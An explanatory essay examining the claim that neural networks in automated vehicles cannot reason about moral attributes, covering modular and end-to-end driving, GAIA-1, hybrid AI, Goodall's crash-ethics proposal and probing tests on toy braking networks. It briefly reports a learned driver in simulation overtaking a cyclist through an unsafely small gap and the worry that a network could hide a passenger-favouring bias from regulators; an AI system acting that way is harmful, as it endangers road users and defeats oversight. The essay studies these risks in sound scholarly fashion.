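# Whether neural networks can reason about moral attributes, and the case for specifying them explicitly in automated driving

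## How an automated vehicle chooses, and what a moral attribute is

An automated vehicle performs the whole driving task itself, at least under defined conditions. The standards body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the vehicle could handle any situation a human driver could. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver keeps watching the road and stays responsible. From Level 3 up, the driver may look away, but a Level 3 driver must take over when warned. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi confined to part of a city, can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts avoiding crashes and reducing their severity as part of the system's job at Levels 3 to 5.

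Robotaxis are everyday technology in about a dozen big US cities, according to Domonoske's *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026). Waymo, the largest operator, claims in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) to have driven more than 200 million driverless miles.

People disagree about whether the software in automated vehicles weighs moral considerations. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, argue that the vehicles' neural networks do not, and that people must write such considerations in explicitly. To judge that argument, it helps to know how a vehicle gets from a camera image to a steering angle, and what counts as a moral consideration.

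### Behind a cyclist on a narrow road

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put the following case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. An automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting. The road has a solid double yellow line, which vehicles may not cross. A cyclist ahead is travelling at half the vehicle's speed. There is no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. Should the vehicle stay behind the cyclist, or cross the line and pass?

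*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design, in which a chain of separate modules determines how the vehicle drives. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the vehicle is on a detailed map. The perception module turns the data into a list of things with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 15 metres ahead doing 20 km/h. The prediction module forecasts where each will be over the next several seconds. The cyclist might ride straight on or swing out around a pothole. The planning module then generates a path for the vehicle, which could mean slowing to 20 km/h or pulling out, and the control module converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

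An error early in the chain affects every later step. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix (2022) recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the system had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Better ethical rules in the planner would not have helped much, because a planner can only protect a person whom the earlier modules have classified as a person.

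### Where the neural networks sit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Any module in the chain can contain one. In its early years, Waymo used many small, specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Engineers wrote and tuned rules by hand around such networks.

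That arrangement has two well-known weaknesses. First, engineers can spend years adding rules for rare situations without ever covering them all. Second, problems arise where the modules connect. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and that a planner working from a list of objects loses whatever the list leaves out. For example, the list might omit the cyclist's glance over her shoulder.

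In response, end-to-end driving uses one learned model to map sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that takes in a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs an action. It needs the command because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on the route. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. In customers' cars, that software still requires a supervising driver, so those cars aren't automated vehicles in the sense used here.

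Some early end-to-end driving systems came close to turning pixels directly into steering, with no recognisable internal parts. But Guan and colleagues show that many current ones keep such parts, including maps of occupied space or representations of individual objects. These systems are still end-to-end because training tunes all the parts together to improve the final driving plan.

Waymo's design combines end-to-end training with explicit structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* takes this as evidence that the well-known contrast between the two companies is exaggerated. Still, Waymo's head of onboard software,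 Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar", a claim in which Waymo has a commercial interest, as the article notes. Because Waymo's vehicles use some explicit structure, an argument about networks with none will not cover every vehicle on the road.

### A detector, a rule and a goal

The terms "sub-symbolic" and "symbolic" are central to this debate, and two components that a vehicle needs at a zebra crossing illustrate the difference between them.

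To build a pedestrian detector, developers feed a network a very large number of images in which people have marked the pedestrians. After each batch, a training program compares the network's output with the marks and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Once trained, the network can find pedestrians in new images. It is called sub-symbolic because its knowledge of what a pedestrian looks like lies in its weights, and no single weight represents "leg" or "pushchair". If an engineer dislikes what the network has learned, there is no written rule to edit, so the usual remedy is more training on different examples. The network can also learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. LaCroix gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a green apple for a pear because all the apples it was trained on were red. Similarly, a detector whose training pedestrians were all on crosswalks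 might have learned partly to detect crosswalks.

An example of a give-way rule is "if a pedestrian is on the crossing or waiting at it, stop before the line". Here "pedestrian", "crossing" and "stop" are symbols, items with a stated meaning that a program manipulates. A lawyer can read the rule and object to it, and an engineer can change "waiting at it" to "within two metres of it" and know what has changed. But the rule cannot be applied until something establishes that a given patch of pixels is a pedestrian and that she is waiting. A modular vehicle uses a detector to establish this, then applies the rule to the result.

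Neither of these is yet a goal. Gros and colleagues use "goal function" as the general term for any mathematical function that scores outcomes or actions, which takes in what engineers variously call loss, reward, objective and utility functions. Training a driving network requires one. The commonest method is imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy human drivers, and a simple goal function for it looks like this:

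L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (fθ(xᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the sensor record at moment i, aᵢ is the steering angle the human driver chose at that moment, fθ(xᵢ) is the angle the network produces with weights θ, and N is the number of recorded moments. Training searches for weights that make L small. The formula contains no term for cyclists. When passing them, the network will tend to leave as much or as little room as the human drivers did.

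Developers often add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Nebot and Berrio Perez say these rewards encode goals such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Someone has to choose those goals, write them down and decide how much each one counts.

Even the most opaque driving network is trained against a goal that a person wrote in symbols. Gros and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that sub-symbolic systems "still require symbolic goal functions". The disagreement is over what the function contains and when it operates. A training loss shapes the network's weights and is not used after training, whereas a goal function inside a planner scores the available paths while the vehicle is on the road. People can also inspect or amend the planner's function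 afterwards without retraining.

### What makes an attribute moral

A moral attribute is a feature of a situation that counts for or against an action on moral grounds. Examples are physical harm to someone and responsibility for the danger. The term is easy to misapply because most of what a vehicle can measure or classify is not a moral attribute.

Speed, for example, is a physical feature. Driving at sixty kilometres an hour has no moral significance on an empty test track, but it has a lot when passing a cyclist, because it makes a collision more likely and any injury more severe. The reason not to pass the cyclist fast is the expected harm, which a program could estimate partly from speed.

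Most people think it matters that the person in the road is a child, but they may think so because children's bodies are more fragile, because children behave less predictably, because nobody can fairly blame a six-year-old for running after a ball, or because a child has more life left to lose. Someone can accept the first reason and reject the last, but a program that stores only the category "child" cannot distinguish between them.

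Crossing on red is a legal status, meaning that the pedestrian broke a traffic rule. Whether that weakens her claim to protection, and by how much, is a separate moral question.

The Moral Machine, the best-known survey in this area, mixed these kinds of thing together. In this online game, which had gathered nearly 40 million choices by the time its results appeared, people chose whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash. The options LaCroix lists include young or elderly, fit or less fit, and crossing legally or jaywalking. When a player spares a child, the researchers learn whom she thinks the vehicle should save, but they can only guess why.

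Reasons also need to be distinguished from behaviour, because knowing that harm matters isn't enough to determine what a planner should do. In their interviews, Suryana and colleagues separated what an expert wanted the vehicle to do ("slow down near pedestrians") from the justification (protecting vulnerable road users), and found that one justification could support opposite actions. When asked about the cyclist and the double yellow line, one expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, since overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to pass, since driving slowly behind a bicycle disrupts the traffic following the vehicle.

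A single feature can also matter for two separate moral reasons. A cyclist weighs far less than a car, so she will come off far worse in a collision, which is a reason of harm. Mass also affects responsibility in the planner from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Because heavy, fast vehicles make roads dangerous, the planner assigns every motorised road user a small share of responsibility based on its mass, even if it obeys the rules, and then gives somewhat less weight to the risk that a responsible party faces. With a law-abiding cyclist, both harm and responsibility are reasons to take extra care. If she rides through a red light, she is just as fragile, so the reason of harm stands, but breaking the rule adds to her responsibility. A program with one variable for "cyclist" and a single weight attached to it could not represent these two reasons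 separately.

### Who carries the risk on an ordinary drive

Public discussion of how automated vehicles should choose has leaned heavily on the trolley problem, a family of philosophical thought experiments in which someone must choose who dies. In the driving version, a vehicle must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its occupant. Himmelreich, in *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, calls extreme situations a distraction from the hard questions that crosswalks and traffic design raise. "Distraction" may be too strong, since such situations could happen and the vehicle would act one way or another, but he is right that most of the decisions arise in everyday driving. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) similarly argues that vehicles must constantly assess dangerous actions, and that how they spread the risk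 among road users is an ethical matter in which a person's vulnerability and consent ought to count.

How the vehicle responds to the cyclist favours some people over others, even if nobody crashes. If it passes her with one metre to spare, its passenger saves a minute and she faces most of the danger. If it leaves two metres, it has to move well into the opposite lane, which shifts some of the danger to its own passenger and anyone coming the other way. If it stays behind her, everyone in the queue loses time and she has a car behind her, which several of the experts thought she might find stressful.

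*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) simulates nearly the same scene, with dense traffic in the opposite lane, and compares a standard learned driver with one that operates under ethical constraints. Both began 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist if nothing changed. The standard driver steered sideways until its time to collision became infinite, meaning that it was no longer on a collision course, and then immediately overtook through an uncomfortably small gap. The constrained driver stayed behind. By that physical measure, the standard driver had removed the danger before it overtook, but it still left the cyclist at risk if she wobbled.

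Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measure how a planner divides risk between road users. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculate it separately for each road user in a pair, because the same crash can be much more severe for one than for the other. Their planner can then minimise the risk to the vehicle (egoistic), the risk to everyone else (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). At a simulated T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective planner stopped and let a car go by. Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk for the vehicle than the egoistic one and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk, because it shifted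 so much risk to the vehicle itself.

In these simulations, the other road users never react, and the researchers set by hand how well those users could anticipate the vehicle's path. The exact percentages therefore won't transfer to a real street, but the trade-off probably will. Weighting the two sides equally is a moral choice, and the cost function makes it explicit.

Crash statistics measure only part of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's vehicles crash 68 per cent less often than human drivers, which is a large moral gain. But Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) observes that a count of collisions leaves out vehicles that stop in bike lanes, pass school buses or block ambulances. Waymo has described keeping out of cycle lanes as "too high a bar", according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis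 to brake or swerve* (2026). A taxi stopped in a cycle lane can force cyclists into traffic, and if another driver hits one of them there, the collision will be recorded against that driver.

The same article reports a Waymo patent for reading body posture, so that a vehicle can recognise that a cyclist is falling and brake or swerve. This is close to the emergency in the thought experiments, where a person falls in front of the car and someone else may be beside it. How bad the vehicle's options are then depends a good deal on how much room it was giving the cyclist before she fell.

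## The argument that neural networks need moral attributes supplied from outside

Software that learned to drive by copying people will give a cyclist about as much room as those people did. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) want vehicles to have a better basis for their choices. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, they write that neural networks may suit tasks such as recognising images but "do not reason according to moral attributes". They conclude that researchers have to study those attributes explicitly if vehicles are to make choices in line with society's values.

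In the study that follows this sentence, volunteers looked at traffic scenes, either as line drawings or as animations, and rated how relevant various attributes were. The study did not test neural networks, so any evidence for the statement about them has to come from the one source the sentence cites for it, the same group's *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* from the year before.

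### The argument step by step

Neither paper sets the argument out in steps. Pieced together from both, it runs as follows:

1. Automated vehicles make choices that put some people's safety or interests ahead of other people's.
2. The neural networks behind those choices do not reason by moral attributes.
3. Without such reasoning, a vehicle's choices will match society's values only by accident.
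4. People can repair this by writing the attributes into an explicit goal function, which the vehicle uses to score its options.
5. The attributes, and how much each one counts, should come from society.

It is hard to dispute that vehicles make morally loaded choices, since even an ordinary left turn divides risk between the passenger and everyone else. One could also accept the last two steps as good practice without holding any particular view of neural networks. The claim that vehicles *need* moral attributes supplied from outside depends on steps 2 and 3.

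"Only by accident" is too strong. An airbag protects people without reasoning about harm because the engineers who designed and tested it did the reasoning. Similarly, a network trained on careful drivers will tend to leave cyclists plenty of room on roads like those in its training data, and that is not an accident. A more defensible version of step 3 is that a network will roughly match what drivers did, which may not be what society wants, especially if most drivers behave badly, and that nobody can count on it in situations unlike its training data. This weaker claim would still describe a serious problem.

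### What the 2024 paper offers in support

Gros and colleagues discuss six problems with relying on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. The problems are adaptability, transparency, control, security, bias and trust.

Their discussion of adaptability comes closest to explaining why networks couldn't reason about morality. They argue that a person can learn an abstract idea from a few examples, while a deep network needs an enormous number and may still fail when the input changes slightly. A person who meets an unexpected road closure revises her understanding of the situation. They think a network will struggle to do this because it has no explicit model of how objects relate to one another and cannot create explanations.

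The case for supplying moral attributes from outside also draws on work by Roli and colleagues on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. For example, a dropped kerb offers a cyclist a way off the road. They argue that no algorithm can fully deal with affordances because nobody can list them all in advance. If the argument works, it counts against the proposed remedy, a symbolic planner, as much as against neural networks, because both are algorithms.

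The factual part of this case is also dated. Waymo now claims more than 200 million driverless miles with a system that relies heavily on learning, and its vehicles must have met many closed roads and erratic cyclists. The system also uses some explicit structure, so its record doesn't prove that a network could manage alone, but it does make it harder to treat rigidity as a general defect of learned driving. A network that copes badly with novelty will struggle with unfamiliar roadworks as well as unfamiliar moral problems, so this weakness gives little reason to supply moral attributes in particular.

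Transparency, control and trust all concern whether people can see into the system. Gros and colleagues accept that some systems can be black boxes, such as a lane-keeping assistant that works and leaves the driver in charge. But an automated vehicle has no supervising driver, so they think people need to be able to check why it acts as it does. After a crash, a court will want an explanation, and engineers need one before they can fix the fault. By control they mean meaningful human control, which is people's ability to understand and influence what an automated system does and to take responsibility for it. People can have this control without driving, and Gros and colleagues want them "before the loop", choosing the vehicle's values while it is being designed.

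They cite a survey in which 61 per cent of respondents said they would not trust a self-driving car with their loved ones or children. They argue that trusting someone to act on your behalf requires some insight into their motives, which an opaque network does not provide.

Security and bias are mainly problems of perception. An attacker can alter a traffic sign so that a network misreads it but people hardly notice the change. A detector whose training images showed mostly white people may be worse at spotting pedestrians with darker skin, a worry that the paper extends from research on face recognition. Both are good reasons to improve perception, but the remedy that Gros and colleagues propose would inherit these problems because it still uses networks for perception. Giving every pedestrian equal weight in the goal function would not help a pedestrian whom the detector had missed.

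The paper is a conceptual review and does not test a network. The researchers didn't show a driving model two scenes that differed only in who had caused the danger, to see whether it drove differently, and they didn't search a model's internal activity for anything corresponding to harm. Much of their argument depends on definitions. For instance, they write that virtue ethics, which judges character and intentions, cannot apply to sub-symbolic AI "by definition".

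The wording also shifts between the two papers. In 2024, the group wrote that a deep-learning model does not develop *explicit* symbolic reasoning, which nearly follows from the meaning of "sub-symbolic". They added that it does not understand the knowledge behind its decisions, but gave no experiment to show this. The 2025 sentence drops "explicit" and says that networks do not reason according to moral attributes. This is a much bigger, empirical claim, and the cited work doesn't establish it.

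### GAIA-1, the paper's example

The 2024 paper examines only one system in detail, GAIA-1, from the self-driving company Wayve. Gros and colleagues describe "Gaia" as Wayve's driving technology, say that it learns to drive directly from raw sensor data, and call it a state-of-the-art example of vehicles based solely on deep learning.

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), the paper by the Wayve researchers who built the system, instead describes it as a generative world model. Such a network predicts how a scene will develop and produces a realistic video of it.

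It works in three stages. A first network turns each video frame into 576 tokens, each of which is one of 8,192 possible codes. The world model itself then receives a sequence of these image tokens, together with text and two numbers that describe the car's motion, its speed and the curvature of its path. From 4,700 hours of driving in London, it learned to predict the next image token. Finally, a video decoder converts the predicted tokens back into smooth footage. In simplified form, the world model's training loss is:

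L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(zₜᵢ | earlier image tokens, text, earlier actions)

Here zₜᵢ is the i-th image token of frame t, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the real footage. Speed and curvature appear only to the right of the vertical bar because they are inputs. The model never outputs them, so it can't give a car driving commands.

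Suppose an engineer gives GAIA-1 a few seconds of video filmed from behind the cyclist on the narrow road. The model will generate a video of the car overtaking if she adds speed and curvature values for pulling out, or staying behind if she adds values for slowing down. It doesn't rank the two videos. Without such values, it generates one of several plausible futures. In one pair of examples, the car goes straight on at a roundabout in the first video and turns right in the second. The model was also too slow to run in real time when Wayve described it.

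Hu and colleagues propose using GAIA-1 as a "neural simulator" for training and testing driving systems. They also suggest incorporating world models into driving models, which implies that they regard the two as separate. More recent work also treats them as separate. *World Models* (2026), a survey, places GAIA-1 and its successor GAIA-2 among the generators of driving scenes, and lists as an open question how far realistic generation improves planning rather than just supplying extra training data.

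Gros and colleagues warn that relying on systems like Gaia may lead to decisions that put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety. GAIA-1 is a weak example of this because it doesn't make driving decisions, and its lack of an ethical goal function is no more surprising than a flight simulator's. The group could probably find a better example among the end-to-end driving networks that several companies, including Wayve, are working on. They would then need to explain how that particular network was trained and what it had learned, which facts about GAIA-1 don't show.

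GAIA-1's videos also contain behaviour nobody programmed. When the researchers made the car steer towards oncoming traffic, the approaching vehicle manoeuvred to avoid a collision. From a single opening clip, the model produced one future in which a white vehicle reversed to give way and another in which the camera car slowed down for it. Hu and colleagues take such videos as a sign that the model understands the rules underlying what it sees. That reading is generous, because the evidence consists of selected clips and a network could reproduce the look of giving way without representing harm or courtesy. Still, the model learned the pattern from footage, without a written give-way rule. Only an examination of the network could show whether it learned anything about why drivers give way.

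The sources also use the word "explicit" in different senses. Gros and colleagues criticise reliance on implicit world models and give Gaia as an example, while *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls GAIA-1 an explicit world model because it generates the future scene step by step. Gros and colleagues use "explicit" for a model that states how objects relate to one another. Both usages are reasonable, but they have different implications for oversight. An engineer can watch a GAIA-1 video and see that the car passes too close to the cyclist, even though the network contains no readable statement about distance.

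### Hybrid AI and the separation of skill from goals

Gros and colleagues propose hybrid AI as a remedy, in which neural networks handle perception, localisation and prediction. An explicit symbolic layer handles goals and reasoning, plans the path, and contains the ethical goal function.

On the narrow road, the networks would detect a cyclist 15 metres ahead and predict her path. The symbolic layer would estimate how overtaking and staying behind would each affect her, the passenger and anyone coming the other way, then choose the option with the better score. This is close to the classic modular design, with an explicit moral score added to the planner.

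The idea of separating the goals from everything else goes back to a 2019 paper by two members of the group, Leon Kester and Peter Werkhoven, with Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Roman Yampolskiy. *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* distinguishes two orthogonal axes, meaning that each can vary without the other. One is the system's ability to solve problems, and the other is its ethical ability, based on human values expressed as numbers.

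The separation is meant to make different people responsible for each axis. In the version for vehicles, developers are responsible for technical performance and regulators oversee the ethical side. If regulators decided that cyclists deserved more protection, they could have a weight in the goal function raised without engineers having to retrain the detector.

A system's skills and goals are not always easy to separate. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay, observes that they are separate in model-based planning, where engineers can swap the world model, the planner or the reward function without changing the rest. Its counterexample is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns what to do from rewards without using a separate world model to plan. A driving network trained this way has its skill and its priorities mixed together in the same weights, so regulators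 who wanted different priorities would have to ask for more training. The separation therefore has to be designed in from the start, and a company with an end-to-end vehicle could not get it simply by attaching a goal function afterwards.

Accounts of what the goal function should contain are also in some tension. Aliman and colleagues say that it should ideally encode "what humans should want". But in a 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester describe augmented utilitarianism, the ethical framework behind the proposal for vehicles, as descriptive and non-normative. Surveying the public for attributes and weights can show what people want, but it can't establish what they should want.

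Gros and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic systems are poor at tasks such as classifying images. These systems also face what they call a knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which means that experts have to supply the rules by hand, and this is slow, expensive and prone to error. Someone must then verify the rules and keep them up to date. As more rules are added, the number of possible chains of reasoning grows until a computer can no longer work through them all.

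They cite a planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues as a model-based planner that works. It used a knowledge graph, a structured set of facts about objects and roads, to reason about risk. It ran in real time and worked across 309 variations of four traffic situations, all of them simulated. As the paper describes it, the planner reasoned about the risk that objects and parts of the road pose, but didn't account for fairness or responsibility.

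A more important concession is that even deep learning needs goal functions in symbolic form. Gros and colleagues explain how developers can use them. If a vehicle should protect pedestrians, its developers can select training data with plenty of crosswalks, school zones and crowded streets. After training, they can grade the vehicle against written guidelines and investigate any failure to stop at a crosswalk.

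This makes it even harder to maintain that a network would match society's values only by accident. Developers deliberately steer the network when they choose the examples, penalise close passes during training and test the result, even if nothing readable in the finished vehicle mentions cyclists or harm. However, they can't easily inspect the network to check what it learned.

### Inability and opacity are different problems

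The two papers conflate the argument that neural networks cannot handle moral attributes with the argument that people cannot inspect or correct what networks do with those attributes.

Gros and colleagues close their case against deep learning with two kinds of claim. They first say that it lacks an explicit representation of ethical considerations, which concerns what the network contains. They then say that it may favour convenience over safety "without humans even realising this", which is partly about what people can see.

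If researchers found a driving network that could tell whether a pedestrian had caused the danger and that drove accordingly, even in unfamiliar situations, the ability argument would be much weaker. The oversight argument would still hold, because regulators still couldn't confirm that the network gave responsibility the weight the public wanted, or adjust that weight if it didn't. Better tools for reading and editing networks would weaken the oversight argument, but they wouldn't help a network that had learned nothing about responsibility.

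The remedies differ too. If networks lack moral attributes, someone has to supply them from outside, but if networks already have them in an unreadable form, supplying a separate, readable set is one option and finding a way to read the existing ones is another.

The oversight argument is the better supported of the two. The material on transparency, control and trust is all relevant to it, and it doesn't depend on GAIA-1 being a driving system. It also supports much of what Gros and colleagues want, because people who cannot check how a vehicle weighs harm have a reason to want that weighting written down, however well the vehicle seems to drive.

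### Goodall's earlier proposal

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made the oversight argument a decade earlier without claiming that networks were incapable of learning ethics. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, imagines an automated vehicle on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can swerve off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. He suggests that the software could score each path with a simple function:

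f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of possible outcomes of a path, P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the vehicle takes that path, and s(x) is its severity. The sum is the expected severity, and the vehicle would look for the path that minimizes it. Goodall considered the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. Aliman and colleagues later turned much the same division into two axes.

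He doubted that people could write the moral part down. If severity means financial cost, the vehicle will choose to hit the cheaper of two cars. If it means likely injury, the vehicle will choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without, which penalizes the rider for wearing one. Fixed rules can also produce bad results. A rule against ever injuring anyone, taken literally, would forbid sudden braking, because braking can cause whiplash. Most people can see that these results are wrong, but they can't write rules in advance that would avoid all such results.

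Goodall therefore looked to machine learning. Computer translation had improved when programs began to learn from examples instead of following rules written by experts, and he thought the same might be true of ethics. He noted that ALVINN, an early driving network, had learned to steer after observing a human driver for two minutes, and that a simple network had already learned to classify hypothetical decisions as moral or not.

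His plan had three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on public rules, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. Where the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the vehicle would brake and evade. In the second phase, people would score the outcomes of simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and a network would learn from the scores. The original rules would remain in force as limits, so the network would deal only with cases they didn't cover. In the third phase, engineers would extract rules from the network and express them in ordinary language, so that investigators could find out why a vehicle had acted as it did.

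Goodall asked for scores because a network that only copies drivers may learn their worst instincts. A driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and few people would call that ethical. Goodall also worried that nobody could trace a network's decisions. Customers want a car that protects them, so a manufacturer has an incentive to favour the passengers in its cars. The manufacturer could hide that preference in a complicated network, and outsiders might discover it only from long-term crash trends.

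Both Goodall and Gros and colleagues want to combine explicit rules or goals with learning, and to use human judgements to guide the result. They differ over whether people or the network should work out which attributes matter. In Goodall's second phase, people judge outcomes and the network finds the pattern in their judgements. Gros and colleagues instead ask people to name and rank the attributes, which then go into a written function. Goodall's method is easier for people, who often know that an outcome is wrong before they can say why, but regulators can't interpret the resulting network.

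Rule extraction was meant to solve that problem, but Goodall admitted that the technique was still at the research stage, that the extracted rules would not represent every decision accurately, and that some might be too complex to help. So a regulator could read all the rules and still not know what the vehicle would do in the bridge scenario.

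## What it takes for a network to represent or reason about a moral attribute

When Gros and colleagues write that neural networks do not reason according to moral attributes, they could be denying any of several things. Taking harm as the attribute, here are five claims someone might make about a network, from weak to strong:

1. Researchers can read information about harm from the network's internal activity. They test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on that activity.
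2. The network uses this information. To test this, researchers alter the activity and see whether the output changes.
3. The network uses the information because of what makes harm matter morally, and not because harm tends to accompany something else. The test is whether its behaviour carries over to new cases where the two come apart.
4. The network combines harm with other attributes, such as responsibility, consistently in new cases. Researchers can check this with sets of related cases whose answers ought to fit together.
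5. The network can state its reasons truthfully. Researchers compare the stated reasons with the causes they have found by experiment.

The order is only rough, since a network could combine attributes consistently while using them for reasons unrelated to morality. The claims also apply to hand-written planners, where a variable that a programmer named "harm" may not measure harm.

### Three toy braking networks

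Three small hypothetical networks each take in a camera image and output the distance from a person, in metres, at which the car starts to brake. Each has a hidden unit, one of the numbers it computes between input and output, that is active when the person is a child.

In the Idle network, deleting this unit leaves braking unchanged. The Motion network brakes earlier for children because they move unpredictably, and the Injury network does so because a collision would hurt them more. Suppose these two compute the braking distance d as follows:

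Motion: d = 20 + 15u

Injury: d = 20 + 15v

Here u is how unpredictably the person is likely to move and v is how badly a collision would hurt them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Along with other cues, the "child" unit raises u in one network and v in the other. If u and v are both 0.8 for a typical child and 0.2 for a typical adult, both networks start braking 32 metres before the child and 23 metres before the adult, so nobody could tell the networks apart on an ordinary street.

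To find out whether "child" is readable, researchers run each network on many labelled images, record the activity h of its hidden units and train a probe such as:

p(child) = σ(w · h + c)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and w and c are learned in training. If the probe does well on images it wasn't trained on, the network contains the information. The probe does well on such images for all three networks.

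A network can pass this test without representing the attribute, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned the distinction on its own. As a control, researchers can give each pedestrian in the footage an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it in other frames showing the same people. If the probe does nearly as well with arbitrary labels, its success with "child" is weak evidence that the network represents that attribute. Researchers can also probe an untrained network for comparison, since much of the information in an image survives even random processing. They also need to balance the images, because if most of the children in the footage are outside schools, the probe may have learned to detect school gates instead of children.

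Reading an attribute from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The Idle network might have come to represent "child" only as a by-product of learning to outline people of different heights. Researchers can test whether it uses the attribute by deleting the unit, which is a simple causal intervention. In real networks, however, the same information often sits in several places, so deleting one unit may change nothing even if the network relies on the information. Before concluding that the network doesn't use it, researchers should remove it everywhere they can find it and check that a newly trained probe can't recover it.

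Researchers can learn more by transplanting activity. They record the relevant activity while the network processes a scene with a child, then insert it while the network processes the same scene with an adult. If the Motion network's braking distance rises from 23 to 30 metres, the transplanted activity accounts for seven of the nine metres by which its braking distances for an adult and a child differ. Researchers should also check that the same edit does not change braking for a parked van, because a crude edit can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to children.

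Many philosophers also hold that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a short adult activates the "child" unit in the Motion network and the car brakes at 32 metres, it makes sense to call this a mistake. In the Idle network, the same activation would have no effect, which is a reason to deny that the network represents children at all, even though a researcher can use a probe to detect them.

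The Motion and Injury networks both use "child", so separating them takes scenes where unpredictability and injury come apart:

| Scene | u | v | Motion brakes at | Injury brakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child on the kerb | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 m | 32 m |
| Toddler strapped into a parked pushchair | 0.2 | 0.8 | 23 m | 32 m |
| Healthy adult darting about after a ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 m | 23 m |
| Empty bin rolling in the wind | 0.8 | 0 | 32 m | 20 m |

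The Motion network brakes as early for the bin as for the child, so it is responding to the chance of hitting anything at all. This chance matters morally because it is part of expected harm. But the Motion network ignores severity, so the toddler gets less protection. Only the Injury network satisfies the third claim, but that doesn't make it the better driver, since it ignores how likely the adult with the ball is to run into the road. A sensible planner would use both the chance of a collision and the severity of the injury.

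The Injury network might still be using height as a stand-in for fragility. If so, it would brake late for a tall, frail man with a walking frame. A network that responds to likely injury should treat children and adults almost alike when the car moves at walking pace, because a collision would hurt neither of them much. Researchers could also raise v directly inside the network while holding u fixed. This is a useful check on the street scenes, because adding a pushchair changes many things in an image at once.

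None of this would show that the network cares about the child. Its developers might have included injury severity only because an insurer wanted smaller payouts. Kant distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it, and a critic could say that the Injury network does only the second. But the same is true of a written goal function, so this is no reason to prefer one to a network. It seems enough for a vehicle's behaviour to respond to the feature that gives people reason for concern, and to keep doing so when misleading cues change.

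The toy networks are too simple to satisfy the fourth claim, because none has a second moral attribute to combine with the first. Suppose the Injury network also estimated responsibility. If one of two otherwise identical cyclists had ridden through a red light, swapping which cyclist did so should swap how the car treats them. Making an injury more severe, with everything else fixed, should never make the car brake later.

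*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* describes a related test of classifiers trained to judge short moral stories. Changing as few as three to five words in a story, so that the correct answer also changed, cut their accuracy from 99.8 per cent to as low as 51 per cent. Pairing a story with a misleading social norm cut it only to 98.8 per cent. Given how badly the classifiers handled the small edits, they may not have been using the norms much, though perhaps they could recognise a misleading one.

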